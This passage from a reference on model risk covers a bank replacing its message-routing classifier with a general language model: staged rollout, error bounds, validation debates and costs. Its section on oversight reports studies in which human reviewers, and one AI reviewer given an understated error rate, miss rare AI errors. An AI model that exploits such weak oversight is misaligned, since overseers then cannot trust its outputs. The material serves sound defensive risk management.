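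Public records of AI incidents rely largely on news reports, which seldom describe the system that was replaced. The AI Incident Database's entry on the chatbot Tessa, *Incident 545*, includes an early article stating that Tessa "wasn't built using generative AI technologies." When The Wall Street Journal first asked Cass's chief executive whether the company had added AI to Tessa, he did not say whether it had generative features, but the newspaper soon reported that it did. Without that later report, the incident would be on record as the failure of a scripted chatbot.

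These cases do not show how often replacements fail, because nobody knows how many organisations have replaced a narrow model with a general one. The failures that became public are also mostly ones that users could see and share, such as diet advice or a swearing chatbot. At the bank, a customer whose fraud report went to the wrong team would probably complain about slow service, and nobody outside the bank would learn that a new model had caused the delay.

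## How much evidence to require before and after the switch

The bank in the running example can limit the harm from such hidden failures by giving the general model responsibility in stages and deciding before each stage which results would halt the rollout.

### The stages of a switch

| Stage | What it can show | What ends it | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on saved messages | Accuracy, negative flips, format errors, new abilities | The model meets every limit the bank set beforehand | Nothing to undo |
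| Shadow running | Behaviour on current messages, response times, refusals | Enough checked cases, over at least a month | Stop sending messages to the general model |
| A small share of live messages | Delays, complaints, how staff use the results | Enough fraud reports with known outcomes | Send everything to the classifier and recheck messages already routed |
| Full use | Rare and seasonal problems | A new model version, or a result outside the limits | Switch to the classifier, if it still works |
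| Retirement of the old classifier | The full saving on upkeep | Nothing; this is the last stage | Rebuild the classifier from saved files |

During shadow running, the classifier still routes messages, so customers see no difference. But the provider already receives their messages, so the bank needs the contract and privacy approval in place before this stage. Shadow running can't show whether staff would notice the general model's mistakes, because nobody acts on its outputs.

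For the live trial, the bank should assign customers to the two models at random. If a manager picks simple messages for the general model, it will look better than it is. The share of customers assigned to the general model also has to be large enough to collect the necessary fraud reports in a reasonable time. A million messages a year is about 2,740 a day, of which about 137 report fraud. With 5% of customers, the general model would receive about seven fraud reports a day and take about six weeks to reach 300.

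Once the general model is in full use, the classifier slowly becomes a worse fallback because it has no label for any new queue the bank adds. The bank should still keep it at least until the general model has been through one version change, since the bank is most likely to need a fallback then.

### What 3,000 cases without a serious error prove

Suppose staff check 3,000 shadow cases and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is r, the chance of finding none in k independent cases is (1 − r)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

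upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If a test of k cases finds no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/k, as Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves. For 3,000 cases, the bound is 0.0998%, or about one in 1,000. The bank handles a million messages a year, so the result would still be consistent with up to about 1,000 serious errors a year. If they were all misrouted fraud reports costing $600 each, they would cost $600,000.

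Only about 150 of the 3,000 messages would report fraud, so the upper bound on errors is about 2% of fraud reports, which is the same 1,000 errors a year. A bank that wants a bound of 0.1% on fraud reports needs a sample with 3,000 fraud reports.

The calculation also assumes that somebody checked every case. If staff read only the messages on which the models disagree, they will miss any fraud report that both models sent to the same wrong queue. A single scam can produce dozens of nearly identical messages, which provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If the bank changes the model or its instructions, it has to start counting again.

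A good model will often fail a test that permits no serious errors. A model that makes one serious error in 5,000 cases on average has about a 45% chance of making at least one in 3,000. A fairer test uses a larger sample and permits a few errors. Allowing up to three in 7,750 cases gives the same upper bound of 0.1% on the serious error rate, and this model would pass about 93% of the time.

Lijo uses the same formula to work out when people can stop checking an AI system's drafts. In one example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find a mistake and ten to repair it, and a missed mistake wastes ten hours. Checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that level, reviewers would need to check 352 drafts and find no mistakes.

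### Outcomes that nobody sees

More shadow running doesn't help when the outcome depends on the decision. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications. Its old model approves 7,000, and a general model would also approve 7,000, but they agree on only 6,300 of these:

| Applicants | Number | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both models | 6,300 | 189 (3%) |
| Approved only by the old model | 700 | 56 (8%) |
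| Approved only by the general model | 700 | Unknown, because the lender refused them |

The general model is better if fewer than 56 of the 700 applicants that only it approves would default. The lender cannot learn this from its records, however long it waits, because the old model refused these applicants. Assuming that they would repay as often as approved applicants with the same general-model score is risky, because the old model may have refused them for a reason that the general model underrates.

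The most direct solution is to lend to a random sample of the 700. If the lender approves 200 of them and eight default, the estimated default rate is 4%, with an upper bound of about 7%. That is fairly good evidence for the general model, though the lender has to accept the eight defaults and perhaps wait a year or more. Smaller loans would limit the losses but may also be easier to repay, which would make the new model look better than it is. After the switch, the lender can no longer see how applicants that only the old model would have approved repay their loans, so it should keep approving a few of those too.

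The bank with the router has a milder version of this problem. When a fraud report reaches the wrong team, the customer may give up and never complain. The bank can find some of these cases by checking where the router sent earlier messages from customers with confirmed fraud on their accounts.

### Whether testing or monitoring should come first

People who manage model risk disagree about how much of this work to do before launch. Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026) reports that most banks gave staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant without validating it, by classifying it as a productivity tool. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model."

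Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, wants banks to classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and to formally validate them before deployment. Sharma accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but argues that validation brings their particular risks, such as invented content, under the bank's normal controls. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* (Sharma, 2026) reports that structured governance cut the rate of invented content from 14.2% to 3.1% in a pilot with 100 excerpts from financial documents. The pilot is only weak evidence for validation itself, because it used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and tested a set of controls.

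Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) also argues against lighter validation. It recommends running the whole system repeatedly on a fixed set of cases and reporting the spread of results as well as the average. If 19 generated reports read well and one leaves out a required company, the average hides the faulty report. The paper also suggests temporarily replacing the general model with another one. If a bank's controls fail during this test, the bank depends too heavily on one provider.

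In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Breeden (2025) recommends continuous monitoring as the primary control, with limits set in advance at which the organisation switches the model off. He calls validation on a single date "necessary but insufficient", because a model that passes every check may still behave unexpectedly weeks later, or on its first day if customers ask something the testers didn't foresee.

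Breeden also argues that there must be a working fallback, because without one managers will be under pressure to keep a faulty system running. When a language model replaces another model, a simpler alternative should keep handling a very small share of tasks, with its own monitoring.

Other guidance bases the amount of validation work on the possible harm. The American guidance SR 26-2 does this through materiality, and the OCC's framework for examiners also considers consequences. *Control 3.8*, an open template for banks that use Copilot, sorts uses of the same product into three tiers, with the lightest requirements for internal productivity, intermediate ones for business decisions, and the strictest for client-facing or lending work.

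The bank can check a router's answers, so the claim that nobody can validate a foundation model is weak in this case. Informa Connect criticizes accuracy as a measure but agrees that it remains useful for tasks with a defined target, such as classifying a customer's intent.

Breeden's case is partly overstated too. Breeden describes language models as continuously learning from new data, but a pinned version does not learn from the bank's customers. The messages and the provider's filters and servers can still change. Breeden also runs a company that sells AI monitoring, which is a reason to look for independent evidence.

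### How well people catch rare errors

The first two views conflict most directly over human review. Sharma calls it "the single most important control" for risks such as invented content. Breeden calls relying on it one of the great fallacies of AI oversight, and the experiments mostly support Breeden's view.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) describes a study in which 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the visible checks. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

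Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but their targeted checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. Many reran the example they had been given. Participants caught half of the defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people don't stay alert for long after one visible mistake.

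Errors in a good router would be much rarer than one in three, which probably makes them harder to catch. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images had one, but 30% when only 1% did. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed students looking for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells. Taking a majority vote among more students raised the miss rate, because they shared a tendency to answer "no".

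False alarms from human reviewers are also a problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers with those rates checked a model that was wrong 1% of the time, only about one in 23 of their objections would concern a real error. Reviewers who are wrong that often may soon stop objecting.

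People may also defer to a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with an obviously wrong mark, which they attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI gave marks 22% further from the fair one than teachers who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, the source made no detectable difference. The bank could avoid some of this deference by not telling reviewers which model chose the queue.

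Paying reviewers for accurate results becomes less effective as the model improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy the employer observes, the cost of keeping reviewers careful grows without limit as the AI system's errors disappear.

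Careful checking changes the result only when the model is wrong, so the rarer errors are, the larger the bonus reviewers need to make care worthwhile. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at 10 cents and catches 80% of errors, while a careless check catches none. If 5% of messages are wrong, the bonus for a correct result must be at least 0.10/(0.05 × 0.8) = $2.50. If 0.1% are wrong, it must be at least $125.

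The bank's general model missed 25 of 100 fraud reports. Even if staff reviewed every message and caught 44% of the missed reports, 86 would reach the right team, compared with 95 under the classifier. Staff would have to catch 20 of the 25 to match the classifier. They might, because reading a short message is easier than finding a fault in a program, but the bank shouldn't assume they will.

Planting known errors among the real cases is the most promising remedy. It makes errors less rare and lets the bank measure how many its reviewers catch. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the images to be labelled but varied their share of the practice images, which came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when that share was 50% rather than 20%, though they raised more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe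 trials* warns that the effect has been hard to reduce, so the bank should keep measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

Breeden's solution is to have a second language model check the first. Staff list statements that must be true of an acceptable result, such as "if the customer denies making a payment, the message goes to the fraud team". The second model checks sampled messages against each statement and passes doubtful ones to a person. Checking specific statements is more precise than asking whether a result is "ethical", and a program doesn't get tired as a human reviewer would.

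But an AI reviewer can also check too little if its instructions understate the drafting model's error rate. Lijo gave one nine figures to check in each of a series of short briefs. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they gave a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used a single model and stated costs, so other reviewers may behave differently. The bank should test its AI reviewer with planted errors, just as it tests its staff.

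### What revalidation costs, and what waiting costs

Monitoring detects a problem only after it has affected customers. If the bank had launched the general model without a test, about 27 more fraud reports a day would have gone to the wrong team, costing around $16,000 a day. Even if monitoring had raised an alarm after a week, the bank and its customers would have lost about $115,000, nearly a year's saving. The test on 2,000 saved messages would have found the problem before anyone was harmed.

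The usual objection is that full validation takes too long to repeat every time a provider retires a model, which now happens roughly once a year. The table estimates the work for the bank, assuming that staff time costs $60 an hour and that labelling a message takes a minute:

| Work | First switch | Each later version |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling two batches of 10,000 messages to set and confirm the review cut-off | 333 hours | 83 hours |
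| Checking 1,500 fraud case files | 50 hours | 13 hours |
| Writing 600 altered and matched messages | 50 hours | 10 hours |
| Checking 3,000 shadow cases | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Analysis, independent review and records | 120 hours | 80 hours |
| Total | 603 hours, or about $36,000 | 236 hours, or about $14,000 |

Testing later versions costs less because the bank can reuse most of its labels, replacing perhaps a quarter each year to keep up with changes in what customers write. Running the general model on all these messages would add less than $100 at Claude Haiku's price.

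These rough assumptions suggest that annual revalidation would use only about an eighth of the bank's $120,000 saving and take two people about three weeks. Those three weeks plus a month of shadow running would just fit within a 60-day notice period. A small firm expecting to save $10,000 a year would lose money on the same programme, and should either test less, because little is at stake, or keep its old model.

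For a routing or scoring task, the evidence favours full validation before use, followed by monitoring for problems the tests could not have found. Breeden is right about unaided human review and about keeping a working fallback. Scaling the work to the consequences of error also makes sense, as long as the rating reflects the kind of case where errors do the most harm rather than the average case.

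### Evidence by consequence of error

The table below is this reference's synthesis, not a regulator's standard. *Low* means an error costs a few dollars and somebody soon corrects it, as in sorting internal help requests. *Medium* means customers lose time or modest sums that the organisation can repay, as with ordinary customer messages. *High* means serious or lasting harm, as with fraud reports, credit decisions or urgent scans. Each level includes the requirements of the one before it.

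| Evidence | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task comparison | Both models on a few hundred labelled cases | A non-inferiority test with a margin set in advance | A separate, stricter margin for each costly group |
| Regressions | Read the negative flips | A regression suite, with flips counted by group | Repeated runs, and a strict limit on flips in costly cases |
| Dependent outputs | A format check | A new review cut-off, set on fresh cases | A second batch to confirm the cut-off; tests of refusals and stated reasons |
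| New abilities | Block whatever the task doesn't need | Tests for hidden instructions, names and dialects | Testers from outside the project team; no tools without a person's approval |
| Version control | Record the model name and rerun a few cases monthly | A pinned version, a daily suite, and full revalidation of each new version | Enough notice in the contract to revalidate, or an open model the organisation runs itself |
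| Staged use | A short live trial | Shadow running, then a small random share | An upper bound on serious errors before each increase in share |
| Fallback | Handle cases by hand | Keep the old model ready through the first version change | Keep a second model in daily use, with written limits for switching over |

An organisation that can't meet a requirement in the high column should reduce what the model decides before it considers relaxing the requirement. For example, a lender that can't give reliable reasons for refusals could use the general model to read documents and leave the decision to its scorecard.

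### When to keep the narrow model or use both

Keeping the narrow model is usually better when its categories rarely change and the organisation already has plenty of labels, because a general model then loses most of its advantage but still needs revalidating every year. Keeping it is also usually better when the system must give identical answers to identical inputs, answer within milliseconds, or produce exact reasons.

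Using both models makes sense when they fail on different cases and some of those failures have serious consequences. It also suits a company that often adds categories, since a trained classifier can handle the familiar ones and pass everything else to the general model. The combined system needs its own validation.

A full replacement is most attractive when the old model leaves many cases unhandled, as Instacart's did, or when the new model is at most slightly worse in every group of cases where errors do serious harm.

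The bank's router falls in the high column because of its fraud queue, and the general model fails the first row. The bank therefore shouldn't replace its classifier with this model. It can instead use both, sending a message to the fraud team if either model chooses that queue and otherwise following the general model. If the test results held for a million messages, the yearly costs would be roughly as follows:

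| Option | Fraud reports sent to the wrong team | Cost of all misrouted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the classifier | 2,500 | $1.8 million |
| Replace it with the general model | 12,500 | $7.8 million |
| Use both | None in the test, but possibly up to 1,500 | $0.4 million to $1.3 million |

The last row assumes that the rule sends an extra 2% of other messages to the fraud team by mistake, at $6 each. The bank has to measure this rate, because too many false alarms would delay help for real victims. If the estimate is about right, catching the fraud reports that the classifier misses would be worth far more than the saving on labelling that first attracted the bank.

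The bank chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs new data to test the rule before relying on it. About 300 new fraud reports with none missed would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 1%. Shadow running would supply that many in a few days, but the bank should continue it for at least a month to include busy periods and more than one kind of scam. If clearer instructions later help the general model find the reports it now misses, the bank can test a full replacement again.

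Both models would then be in daily use, as Breeden recommends, but the classifier would be only a partial fallback. If the bank retrains it only for fraud, the classifier can still protect fraud victims when the general model fails, but it can't reliably sort the other 2,600 or so messages a day. At 30 seconds each, sorting those by hand would take about 22 hours, a full day's work for roughly three people. The bank should decide in advance who those people are and let them practise.
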